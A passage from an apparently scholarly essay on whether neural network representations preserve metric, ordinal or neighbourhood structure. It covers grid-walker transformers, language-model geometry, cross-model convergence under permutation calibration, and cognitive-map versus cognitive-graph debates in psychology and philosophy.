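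The next part of the network, a set of nonlinear units, bends this grid to suit the prediction, and the same probes then have an $R^2$ of only 0.08 to 0.86. The grid bends because the correct prediction is not linear in position. For a walker that must return to its start, the prediction depends on $\operatorname{artanh}(u/\tau)$, where $u=x+y$ is the walker's position along one diagonal and $\tau$ is the number of moves left. This function rises more steeply towards the edge. After seven moves, the positions $u=1, 3, 5$ and 7 are equally spaced in the world, but the gaps between their artanh values are 0.158, 0.170 and 0.197.

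The obstacles cause a more severe distortion. They restrict a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) to moving up or down with equal probability, so a network that predicts perfectly must give all three positions the same output. The true nearest neighbours of (0, 0) at that time step include (1, 1), but its nearest neighbours in the output are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), at a distance of zero. The output therefore fails all three levels, but the activations after attention still separate the positions, so anyone who makes a claim about a network's map has to say which layer they mean.

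Accurate prediction doesn't require such a clean early grid, either. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, which update a running state after every move, and most of them predicted about as well as the transformers. The three coordinates accounted for only 48 to 79 per cent of the variance in the recurrent networks' states.

### Why text produces circles and curved sheets

Language models learn about months, years and places from text, a task that nobody designs around geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the layouts of these concepts from the single assumption that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance $d$ between the things they name. May and June, for example, would occur together at the same rate relative to chance as October and November, because both pairs are one month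 apart.

In a word-embedding model with enough dimensions, the inner product of two embeddings then equals some function $C(d)$. As in the earlier example of the US states, such embeddings keep the ranking of distances perfectly if $C$ decreases throughout. But the layout can't be flat. Every embedding has the same inner product with itself, $C(0)$, so they all have the same length and lie on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so three or more years can't lie on a line. A plane meets a sphere in at most a circle, so places that fill a region form a curved sheet rather than a flat map.

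Months form a closed loop because December is next to January. How often two months or two years occur together falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. If we take a decay length of six months and add up the contributions from successive years, the embeddings of months one to six steps apart have distances of 0.55, 0.73, 0.84, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96. The ranking is correct, but opposite months are only 1.8 times as far apart as adjacent ones. The true ratio is 6, and on a perfect circle the straight-line ratio would be 3.9.

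The difference arises because the embeddings form a sum of waves rather than a simple circle. The first wave completes one cycle per year, the second completes two, and so on. The slowest wave is the largest and produces the circle seen in plots of the first two principal components. With the same decay length, it accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with similar ripples.

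A linear probe can also succeed on a curved layout by adding up enough of these waves to approximate a straight coordinate. The theory predicts that the probe's squared error falls in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of principal components and $D$ is the dimension of the true space. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map. The slow gain that Gurnee and Tegmark saw as they added components fits this pattern.

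The months still formed a circle in the correct order after the researchers deleted all month–month co-occurrences from their Wikipedia statistics and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. They left out May, which has other meanings. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information as the deleted co-occurrences, because each occurs more often with some months than with others. Number words, which have no season, did not restore the circle.

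The predicted shapes also matched plots and tables of inner products from large language models. This supports the theory but doesn't test the ranking. A perfect ranking is guaranteed only for embeddings that satisfy the assumption exactly and have enough dimensions.

Small errors also do the most damage at long distances. In the months example, the embedding distances for months five apart and six apart differ by little more than 1 per cent. This fits the finding in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that cosine distance tracks meaning only between nearby concepts, while the ranking holds farther out. Both findings are reasons not to treat long distances in a language model as proportional to the true distances. According to the theory, a correct ranking at long range may also depend on very small differences, so researchers should test it separately from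 the ranking at short range.

### Grid cells and distance along a surface

Grid cells raise the same problem in a stronger form. Each cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Cells in the same group have lattices with the same spacing, but shifted relative to one another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* notes that such a firing pattern resembles a few overlapping waves.

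An idealised group can be built from three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Its activity is six numbers, the cosine and sine of each wave at the animal's position. If the spacing is 50 cm and the animal walks along a row of the lattice, the distances from the group's starting activity are as follows.

| Distance walked | Straight line between activities | Path followed along the surface |
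|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| 20 cm | 2.69 | 3.55 |
| 25 cm | 2.83 | 4.44 |
| 40 cm | 1.66 | 7.11 |
| 50 cm | 0 | 8.89 |

Every cell in the group returns to its initial activity after 50 cm. The straight-line distance between activity patterns is the same for a place 40 cm away as for one 10 cm away, so this measure fails the ordinal test. The activity repeats in two independent directions, and joining the matching edges of the repeating patch gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

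The path along that surface grows by 0.178 for every centimetre the animal walks, in any direction. For places less than 25 cm apart, half the lattice spacing, the shortest route over the torus is therefore exactly proportional to the real distance. For places farther apart it may not be, because the torus offers a shortcut. At 40 cm, for example, the shortest route is only 1.78 long. A second group of cells with a spacing of 70 cm and the same orientation would resolve this case, because the combined pattern along the row repeats only every 3.5 m.

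When Yu and colleagues trained variants of their path-integration module on simulated rat movements, two developed hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells, and another developed square ones. Yu and colleagues measured how accurately each module tracked position, but not the distances among its activities. A low Spearman correlation in straight-line distance would be weak evidence that a network with a grid-like code lacks a map, since the idealised grid code would fail the same test.

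### Levels tested and levels supported

The final column gives the highest level the evidence supports. "Partial" means the score is better than chance or a comparison network but far from perfect.

| Study and stage | Metric | Ordinal | Neighbourhood | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, raw tokens | Fails | Partial (Spearman 0.62) | Partial (26% shared) | A rough ranking |
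| Duan and colleagues, map fitted to each scene | Partial (Pearson 0.86) | Partial (Spearman 0.88) | Partial (47% shared) | A good but imperfect ranking of decoded distances |
| Yu and colleagues, navigation model | Not tested | Not tested | Partial (relative gains) | Partial neighbourhoods |
| Park, distance task only | Ruled out by the plots | Not tested | Not tested | None established, though coordinates are decodable |
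| Park, all seven tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None established, though a plot resembles the map |
| *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, after attention | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None established, though each time step has a nearly linear grid |
| The same study, ideal output with obstacles | Fails by calculation | Fails by calculation | Fails by calculation | None |
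| *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* | Ruled out by the theory | Implied by the theory, no rank test | Implied by the theory, month order checked in a plot | Ordinal in theory |

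## Do different networks agree on distances or only on neighbours?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence was that, on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models.

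The three levels of preservation also apply when comparing two networks, with the second network's distance table replacing the true distances. The vision model receives each image, and the language model receives its caption. Huh and colleagues compared networks at the neighbourhood level. Their score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of common neighbours from the earlier tests, computed between the two networks. With *k* = 10, its chance level is about 0.01.

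### Why larger networks can look more alike

Another popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from the double-centred table of inner products used in classical scaling. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two networks,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score equals 1 exactly when the tables are proportional, so a score of 1 means metric agreement. Compared with the road, the scaled copy of the five towns scores 1, the root copy 0.96 and the bent copy 0.90.

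However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks also get a positive CKA, which grows with their width (the length of their activation vectors). This happens because the diagonal of each table holds every item's inner product with itself. Those entries are positive in both tables, so they still raise CKA when the captions are shuffled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles as $\sqrt{p_K p_L}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of items and $p$ is the effective number of dimensions of a network's activations. With 1,024 items, two networks with 50 effective dimensions each get 0.05 by chance, but two with 400 get 0.39. Mutual neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every width.

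Greater depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 scores, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. Even if the scores reflect only chance, the highest of 1,600 will usually exceed the highest of 144.

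### Permutation calibration and what survives it

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole search on shuffled data.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Sort $T$ and the shuffled results together, and find the threshold $c$ that separates off the top 5 per cent.
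4. Report $(T-c)/(1-c)$, or zero if $T$ is below $c$.

A perfect score stays at 1, while a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. The Mantel test shuffles items in the same way, but it doesn't account for a search over layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and correlated the scores with the language models' capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes alignment, which they computed for fewer pairs. For mutual neighbour overlap, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance under both kinds of score, so the networks have some global structure in common. But calibration removed most of the evidence that this global agreement grows with capability.

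Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items, and found no agreement after calibration. More capable networks agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

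### Shared spanning trees

CKA depends on the sizes of the distances between all pairs of items, while neighbour overlap depends only on which items are nearby. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a score that covers the whole data set but still uses only the items' identities, not the sizes of their distances.

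Their score compares minimum spanning trees, which contain the links that join separate pieces in persistent homology. A tree for $n$ items has $n-1$ links, and the score is the fraction that two networks' trees share. After a random shuffle, two trees share about two links on average, however many items there are. For the five towns, the tree is A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E on the road and in all three copies, so every copy gets a perfect score.

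You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items and the same calibration, and again compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. Neighbour overlap and tree overlap were both above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. Across pairs, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.968. They concluded that agreement on which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

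### Requiring the distances to match

They then tested distances without changing the neighbours or trees. For each network, they divided all distances by the 90th percentile, which removes differences in overall size. If $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the resulting distances between items $i$ and $j$ in two networks, a shared link counts with the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X(i,j)-\log \tilde d_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right).$$

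The weight of a link is the ratio of the shorter distance to the longer one, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A link with equal distances has a weight of 1, and a smaller $\tau$ lowers the weight more for the same mismatch. The last two columns of the table give the average calibrated score as a percentage of the score without weights.

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 1% | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
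|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall to below 6 per cent is mostly a consequence of the formula. No weight can exceed 1, and every weight below 1 shrinks as τ does, so the score would fall for any two networks whose distances aren't identical. If the mismatches followed an exponential distribution on the logarithmic scale, with a mean equivalent to a difference of about 18 per cent, the neighbour score would keep 86, 38 and 6 per cent of its value as τ shrinks, ignoring calibration. That is close to what You and colleagues measured. Even an average difference of only 18 per cent may not mean much, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

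A better test is whether larger models still agree more when the score takes distances into account. You et al. measured this with the Spearman correlation between model size and score within each family of models. Multiplying all scores by the same positive factor doesn't change this correlation, so lower scores don't necessarily reduce it.

| Trend with size | No weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
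|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language models, trees | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision models, neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision models, trees | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four trends weaken, and each decline is statistically significant in permutation tests. The final column deserves little trust, though, because at that setting the neighbour score keeps only 0.08 per cent of its value. That is the weight of at most eight or nine links out of 10,240, so a few accidental matches could change the order of the models. The middle columns are more reliable. At τ = 0.1, the trend with language-model size has lost at least half its strength, but the trend with vision-model size is still strong. This supports the claim that convergence on distances is weaker, but not that it is absent.

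The results were similar when You et al. compared cosine similarities instead of distances, when they adjusted distances to the local shape of the data, and when they replaced images with videos.

Neighbour sets and spanning trees depend only on the ranking of distances, so the root copy keeps both. Its weighted tree score, however, is 0.50 at τ = 1 and practically zero at τ = 0.01. Two networks could therefore rank all distances identically and still produce the pattern You and colleagues found. Their scores don't measure agreement on the ranking itself, so we can't tell from them whether the networks agree on it.

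### A lattice of criteria

Shi and colleagues organise these comparisons by strength. A criterion specifies what to compare, how much error to allow and how to process the data. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main chain of criteria, from strongest to weakest, is as follows.

1. All distances are equal.
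2. Distances are equal up to a common factor (metric agreement).
3. Distances are equal up to a common factor and an added constant, as when the earlier network added 10 to every road distance.
4. All distances have the same ranking (ordinal agreement).
5. Each item ranks the other items in the same order.
6. Each item has the same *k* nearest neighbours.
7. The neighbour graph has the same connected pieces.

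The full ranking of distances determines both the spanning tree and the neighbour lists, but neither of these determines the other. The bent copy has the same tree as the road but different neighbour sets for *k* = 2. The reverse can happen with four places at the corners of a rectangle 2 km wide and 1 km high. Moving one bottom corner slightly can make the bottom side 2.1 or 1.9 km long. Each place ranks the other three in the same order either way, but the tree includes the top side if the bottom is 2.1 km long and the bottom side if it is 1.9 km long.

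Criteria for agreement between networks can form a lattice even if some of them can't be ranked against each other. In a lattice, any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply. Shi and colleagues use this structure to explain why studies of the same models disagree. In its idealised form, the Platonic hypothesis implies that networks agree on all distances, which is the strongest criterion in the lattice, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest.

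The lattice also makes the tree result less surprising. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to any other. For the five towns, these links make up the whole tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88 per cent of the shared tree links. The remaining links, which connect larger groups, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but this overlap had no established trend with model size. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement, and its correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap is weak evidence of global convergence.

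### Do the networks share a ranking?

Shi and colleagues also tested whether networks rank distances the same way, which You and colleagues did not. They predicted one network's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with a monotone curve, which would fit perfectly if the networks shared a ranking. For the typical pair, the curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy than the line did. The remaining mismatch is therefore mostly scatter, so the two networks also rank many distances differently.

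In theory, two networks can rank distances identically but disagree on the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two contrastive training objectives, which teach a network to place related items close together. With unlimited data, one objective recovers the true squared distance $D$, and the other produces $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$ for a constant $t$. This always rises with $D$ but flattens at long range, so it preserves the ranking of distances but not their proportions. But among real image networks trained with the two objectives, all 64 pairs failed even the test for shared neighbours, and a monotone curve typically removed only 15 per cent of the error left by a straight-line fit.

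Distances can also differ between two training runs of the same network. If one run doubles a coordinate of its activations and the next layer halves the weight on that coordinate, the distances change without affecting the outputs. Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Without a penalty on large weights, the random starting weights determined how the representation was stretched, and none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours within the tolerance, however large the finite training sample. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

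### How secure are the trends?

Shi and colleagues dispute the claim that calibration rules out growing global agreement. The threshold for CKA depends on the layer with the highest chance score, and that score can grow faster than the observed maximum. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. After calibration they score 0.25 and 0.17, so the larger model now scores lower. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this is weak evidence by itself because it covers only three model sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the maximum, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested.

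This account predicts that calibration should barely affect a version of CKA whose chance level is already zero. Shi and colleagues found this within each family, but Gröger and colleagues, who pooled all families, found that calibration reduced the trend for an unbiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01. So it remains unclear whether global agreement grows with capability.

The neighbour trend isn't fully reliable either. All these studies follow Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme activation values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ language models and compared middle layers, the trend in neighbour overlap reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

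The overlap also depends on the number of images. With *k* = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. Absolute agreement in the larger set was therefore low, at less than 1% of the ten nearest neighbours, but the overlap relative to chance rose from about 2 times to 14 times. The larger set is a finer test, because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer than the ten nearest of 256. When *k* grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly constant. A claim about shared neighbours should therefore report *k* as a fraction of the data set.

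### Agreement between networks is not agreement with the world

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that either network is right. Suppose two networks both represent the five towns by position and number of market stalls, as in the earlier example. Their distance tables are identical, so they agree on distances, rankings and neighbours, but both give every town the wrong nearest neighbour by road. Real networks trained on the same biased descriptions may similarly acquire the same errors.

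Disagreement is more informative when a true distance table exists. If two networks both preserved the true distances, their tables would be proportional to the true table and therefore to each other, so a mismatch proves that at least one network doesn't preserve them. The same reasoning applies to rankings and neighbours. But nobody has a true distance table for 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images and captions, so we can't tell from these comparisons which network is more accurate.

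## Which level justifies calling a representation a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark used the word "map" because a linear probe could read coordinates from Llama-2. For Barenholtz, a map must also put places in the right order within each country, which none of the representations he tested did well. Psychologists have argued about the word since 1948, when Edward Tolman proposed that rats navigate with a "cognitive map". They have built mazes in which rival accounts of the map predict different behaviour.

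### Novel shortcuts

On the metric position, a map has to preserve distances and angles, because an animal needs both to work out a route it has never taken. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel made this argument in 1990. Gallistel and Cramer's *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* (1996) describes how an animal could build such a map. The animal keeps a running total of its movements, which gives its position relative to home. When it sees a landmark, it adds the landmark's position relative to its own body to this total. The sum is the landmark's position relative to home, so landmarks seen at different times end up in one coordinate system.

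Suppose someone has walked from H to F and from H to U in the anchoring example, but never between F and U. F is 29 km east and 3 km south of H, and U is 4 km east and 22 km north of H. Subtracting the first position from the second puts U 25 km west and 25 km north of F, so the shortcut from F to U runs north-west for 35.4 km. Going back through H would be 51.5 km. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2021) quotes a later definition by Gallistel and a colleague that makes such calculations part of the map. It defines a map as a set of vectors in two or three dimensions, together with the vector operations that navigation needs.

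The scaled copy of the five towns allows this kind of arithmetic because travelling 1 km towards E always adds 2 to the activation. In the root copy, each stretch of road points in a new direction, so the arithmetic fails even though the ranking is perfect.

Warren (2019), in *Non Euclidean navigation*, objects that there is little evidence of animals or people finding shortcuts this way. When Tolman and colleagues blocked the path that rats had learned to a food box in a 1946 experiment, 36 per cent of the rats took the most direct of twelve alternatives, but they could have been walking towards a lamp that marked the box throughout. When people point to places they know, their average errors range from 20 to 100 degrees across studies. Gallistel cites ant navigation as evidence for metric maps, but *Computation and cognitive maps* describes results in which ants violate symmetry, the rule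 that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

A defender of the metric position can reply that an inaccurate map is still a map. Warren accepts this, since even a badly distorted layout can obey Euclidean geometry. He objects that nobody has specified how much error would refute the hypothesis. With networks we can measure the error, for example by scale-normalised stress, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

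### The London Underground diagram

The London Underground diagram severely distorts distances and directions, but passengers use it to plan journeys they have never made. It works because it shows which stations are linked and in what order. On the graph position, navigation requires only a network of places and links, perhaps with some rough distances.

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Warren uses "map" only for a representation with global coordinates, as do Peer and colleagues, and both call the alternative a cognitive graph. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, defend metric representations but count a subway chart as an everyday map.

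Stations linked on the diagram aren't always nearest neighbours on the ground. Two stations on different lines may be a short walk apart but several stops and a change of train from each other. A nearest-neighbour test based on distances over the ground would therefore show errors even in a perfect copy of the diagram. A fair test would use distances along the lines.

The bent copy resembles the Underground diagram, because its nearest-neighbour links follow the road even though its layout turns two corners that the road doesn't. But the neighbourhood size matters for navigation. With two neighbours per town, a direct link appears from A to E, and a traveller who relied on it would look for a road that isn't there.

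Links alone don't explain how people navigate. Someone who knew only that H is linked to F and U could travel from F to U through H, but couldn't find the shortcut. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then asked them to walk between objects, sometimes with the shortest route blocked. When people reached the target after a blocked route, 90 per cent of their paths were ones they had never walked, which a graph would allow. But where two routes had the same number of links, so that a graph without distances would give no reason to prefer either, people took the one that was shorter in metres on 63 per cent of successful trials and the longer one on only 22 per cent.

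Warren's answer is a labelled graph, in which each link has an approximate length and each junction has approximate angles. The shortcut from F to U can then be calculated by trigonometry. The two links at H are 29.2 and 22.4 km long and meet at 85.6 degrees, so the shortcut is 35.4 km, as before. People tend to remember junctions as right angles, but even with 90 degrees at H, the calculated shortcut is 36.7 km and its direction is wrong by less than 2 degrees.

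Landmarks can correct larger errors. In an experiment that Warren describes, people who tried to walk a shortcut across a virtual desert missed the target by 47 per cent of the straight-line distance. When coloured poles were scattered across the desert, the error fell to 11 per cent. Ericson and Warren (2020), in *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, tested labelled graphs against several alternatives, including one that recorded only which regions are adjacent, and favoured the labelled graph.

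A labelled graph doesn't fit neatly into the three levels of preservation, because its labels can be inconsistent. They could make A–B 1 km, B–C 2 km and A–C 3.6 km, although the direct route from A to C can't be longer than the 3 km route through B. Straight-line distances between activations always satisfy this constraint and are always symmetric. If a network did learn inconsistent distances, or different distances for the two directions of a one-way street, it would have to store them elsewhere, for example in how activations change after a move, and a distance table would not show them.

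### Walking through wormholes

A labelled graph can be inconsistent and a metric map can't, so a building with impossible geometry should distinguish between them. Warren and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, asked people wearing headsets to explore a virtual maze on foot. Two invisible wormholes instantly moved walkers to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees. The views at both ends matched, so hardly anyone noticed. A second group learned a version of the maze without wormholes.

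The walls then disappeared, and people walked straight towards where they remembered the objects being. The average heading was off by 4.4 degrees in the ordinary group and by 37.4 degrees in the wormhole group. The wormhole group's error was in the direction of the wormholes and close to the 45 degrees that Warren and colleagues expected from a labelled graph. The same person could walk correctly from home to an object, then set out for it from a different object and end up 6 metres away, which is inconsistent with a map that gives each object a single location.

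Baumann and Mallot dispute this conclusion. They built a labelled graph of the wormhole maze, then searched for positions in the plane whose distances and angles matched the labels as closely as possible. The result was an ordinary flat map with large distortions, and it predicted people's headings as well as the graph did.

They also give a reason why a brain might take this extra step. With the three inconsistent labels above, the best layout on a line spreads the 0.6 km discrepancy over all three distances, making them 1.2, 2.2 and 3.4 km. If a new measurement then puts A–C at 3 km, the other two distances return to 1 and 2 km without being measured again. In a labelled graph, the new measurement would change only the label for A–C.

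Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a single distorted map. Warren describes a looped corridor with seven objects, which closed on itself only because the virtual world secretly rotated by 108 degrees. People pointed to the objects in clockwise order on some trials and anticlockwise on others. Their errors grew to the left when they went clockwise and to the right when they went anticlockwise. With a single map, the direction to an object would be the same whatever the order of the questions. But these results were unpublished when Warren reported them, and the errors stopped growing at the fourth object, perhaps because people partly averaged the clockwise and anticlockwise routes.

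Impossible mazes may also change how people navigate. *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* summarises an experiment in which people in an ordinary maze mostly chose the shortest route, while people in mazes with wormholes mostly repeated choices that had worked before. Results from wormhole mazes may therefore not show what people learn in normal surroundings.

Peer and colleagues think that people have both kinds of representation and use whichever suits the problem. They cite a brain-imaging study of people finding their way around Soho in London, where activity in the front of the hippocampus followed the straight-line distance to the goal and activity in the back followed the distance along the streets. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* (Dabaghian and colleagues, 2014) reports evidence for the graph in rats. The researchers changed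 the shape of a track while the rats ran along it, and neurons in the hippocampus kept firing at the same stretches of track even when those stretches had moved.

The Soho study raises a practical problem for work on neural networks. Straight-line and street distances usually correlate strongly, so a network that learned only street distances could still score well against straight-line distances. Researchers should compare the activations with both sets of distances and choose test pairs of places for which the two differ widely, such as those on opposite banks of a river.

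### Does recoverability close the gap?

Given enough places and the right number of dimensions, the ranking of the distances between places determines those distances up to scale. This might suggest that an ordinal representation is already a metric map. The root copy seems to support that conclusion, because squaring any of its distances gives the road distance in kilometres, and a few known distances would be enough to suggest this rule.

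Recoverability alone is too weak a standard, because it would also make maps of texts and timetables. Researchers have recovered the rough layout of cities from how often their names occur together in text, and a layout of five Swiss cities from a railway timetable. The standard would also remove the difference between Warren's view and that of Baumann and Mallot, since a labelled graph with accurate labels contains everything needed to draw the map.

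For the representation to count as metric, the system itself must recover the true distances. If later layers square the distances in the root copy, the network can use the distances in kilometres. If no layer does so, only a researcher who knows about the square root can treat the representation as metric. Park's distance network met this requirement, because it answered questions about distance accurately even though the distances among its activations were not proportional to the true ones.

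Behaviour may not show whether a system has done the conversion. Muryy and Glennerster point out in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* that a labelled graph can become so accurate that people would point to unseen objects as well as they would with a Euclidean map. Baumann and Mallot's argument suggests that a better test is to correct one distance and see whether related ones change. Park's experiment with invented Atlantic cities came close to this. What the network learned from extra training on distances did not carry over to its other tasks, so the new distances had not become positions that the rest of the network could use.

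### Correspondences that the system uses

The use position starts from this question of access. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that matches between structures are too easy to find to explain representation by themselves. Even a clear match may play no part in how a system works. He therefore counts a correspondence only if the system can and does use it. Artiga (2026) describes a family of similar views, on which using such correspondences separates central cases of representation from mere detectors. A detector responds when one thing is present, without relying on how its states relate to one another.

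A street map shut in a drawer is still a map, because people made it to be read and anyone who takes it out can read it. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, treats representing as an action that involves a user and a context, for which shared structure is necessary but not sufficient. On that view, activations could be a map for the researcher who decodes them but not for the network that produced them. Anyone who says that a network "has a map" would then need to specify the user.

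The use position doesn't favour any of the three levels. The robot that had to identify its closest landmark, for example, used the ranking of distances from its own position but didn't need their proportions. If every later layer of a network used only each item's nearest neighbour, the bent copy would be as good a map for the network as the more accurate scaled copy.

It is difficult to show that a network uses its representation at a particular level, as TaxiGPT illustrates. Beckmann and colleagues adopt two conditions from the philosophical literature, citing Shea's 2014 paper and a 2026 work by Williams. The network's states must match the structure of the world, and the network must use that match. To test the second condition, they replaced the taxi's encoded position with an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the network's next move would lead from there to the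 destination. It did in at least one case for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

The result shows that the network uses the identity of the current intersection and the moves available there. It would have been the same if each intersection's activation pattern were an arbitrary label, unrelated to the patterns of nearby intersections. The test is therefore evidence that the network uses a graph, but not that it uses distances among activations. TaxiGPT's compass is better evidence that the network uses metric information, since it encodes a direction across the city and affects which move the network chooses.

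A preserved neighbourhood can also be useful without working as a map. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, discusses sets of representations in which similar states stand for similar things, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items. He argues that philosophers have confused this organisation with structural representation, in which relations among the states themselves represent relations in the world. TaxiGPT's grouping of intersections by legal moves seems to be organisation in this sense. This grouping makes it less harmful to confuse one intersection with another, but no later step has to use the distance between two activations as a quantity.

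### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point to Shea's remark that matches are too easy to find. Bertrand Russell had argued that our knowledge of the physical world is mostly knowledge of its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied in 1928 that any collection with enough members can have any structure, because we can always define a relation that arranges the members in the required pattern. If we learn only that some relation with a certain structure exists, we learn nothing except how many things there are.

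In the network that represents towns by position and market stalls, for example, the activation nearest to each town's belongs to a town that is not its nearest neighbour on the road. But the five activations all differ, so we can define a new "distance" that is 1 between the activations for A and B, 12 between those for A and E, and so on for all ten pairs. Under this distance, the network is a perfect metric copy of the road.

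We can prevent this trick by choosing the distance measure before looking at the activations. If we choose straight-line distance, most networks will fail, so a pass is informative. For example, the root copy has the same ranking as the road under only one of the 120 ways to assign the five names to its activations.

In practice, researchers may try many layers, several distance measures and a range of neighbourhood sizes, and each option adds another relation that could match by chance. A linear probe makes this problem worse, because training selects the relation. A probe with enough weights can fit any coordinates, so Newman's objection applies in full to its score on the places it was trained on. The remedy is to test the probe on items from held-out regions, where the fitted relation has to predict positions that weren't used to choose it.

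Anchors are less helpful. If we haven't fixed the relation, we can still define one that agrees with the anchors. Once we have fixed it, we can use anchors to determine the layout's orientation and to distinguish the pitch ring of twelve notes from the circle of fifths. These ambiguities are real, but the one Newman raised was about the choice of relation.

Causal use is a better answer, because the network's own computations then determine which relation counts. A later layer could respond to the invented distance between towns only if it stored all ten values itself. The later layer would then hold the layout, and the activations would only identify the towns. The same happens when a probe learns each country's latitude from its training data. If a layer instead applies one simple operation to every pair of activations and gets the right distance for pairs it was not trained on, the layout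 must be in the activations.

Even this answer depends on researchers changing a distance among activations and checking that the output changes to match. Swapping one place for another, as in the taxi experiment, shows only that the network represents which place is involved.

### A separate claim for each level

The graded position matches each level to the claims it supports, rather than choosing one level that deserves to be called a map. Metric preservation supports claims about how far apart things are, ordinal preservation about which of two things is nearer, and neighbourhood preservation about what is next to what. The approach has a precedent in mathematics. As Warren recounts, Felix Klein proposed in 1872 to classify geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. Euclidean geometry preserves the most structure, followed by affine, projective and topological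 geometry.

The uniqueness theorem implies that on a whole plane, the ranking of distances already fixes their proportions, so Klein's list of geometries has no separate ordinal one. The ordinal level differs from the level of proportions only when there are finitely many items or the copy has extra dimensions, and a network's activations meet both conditions.

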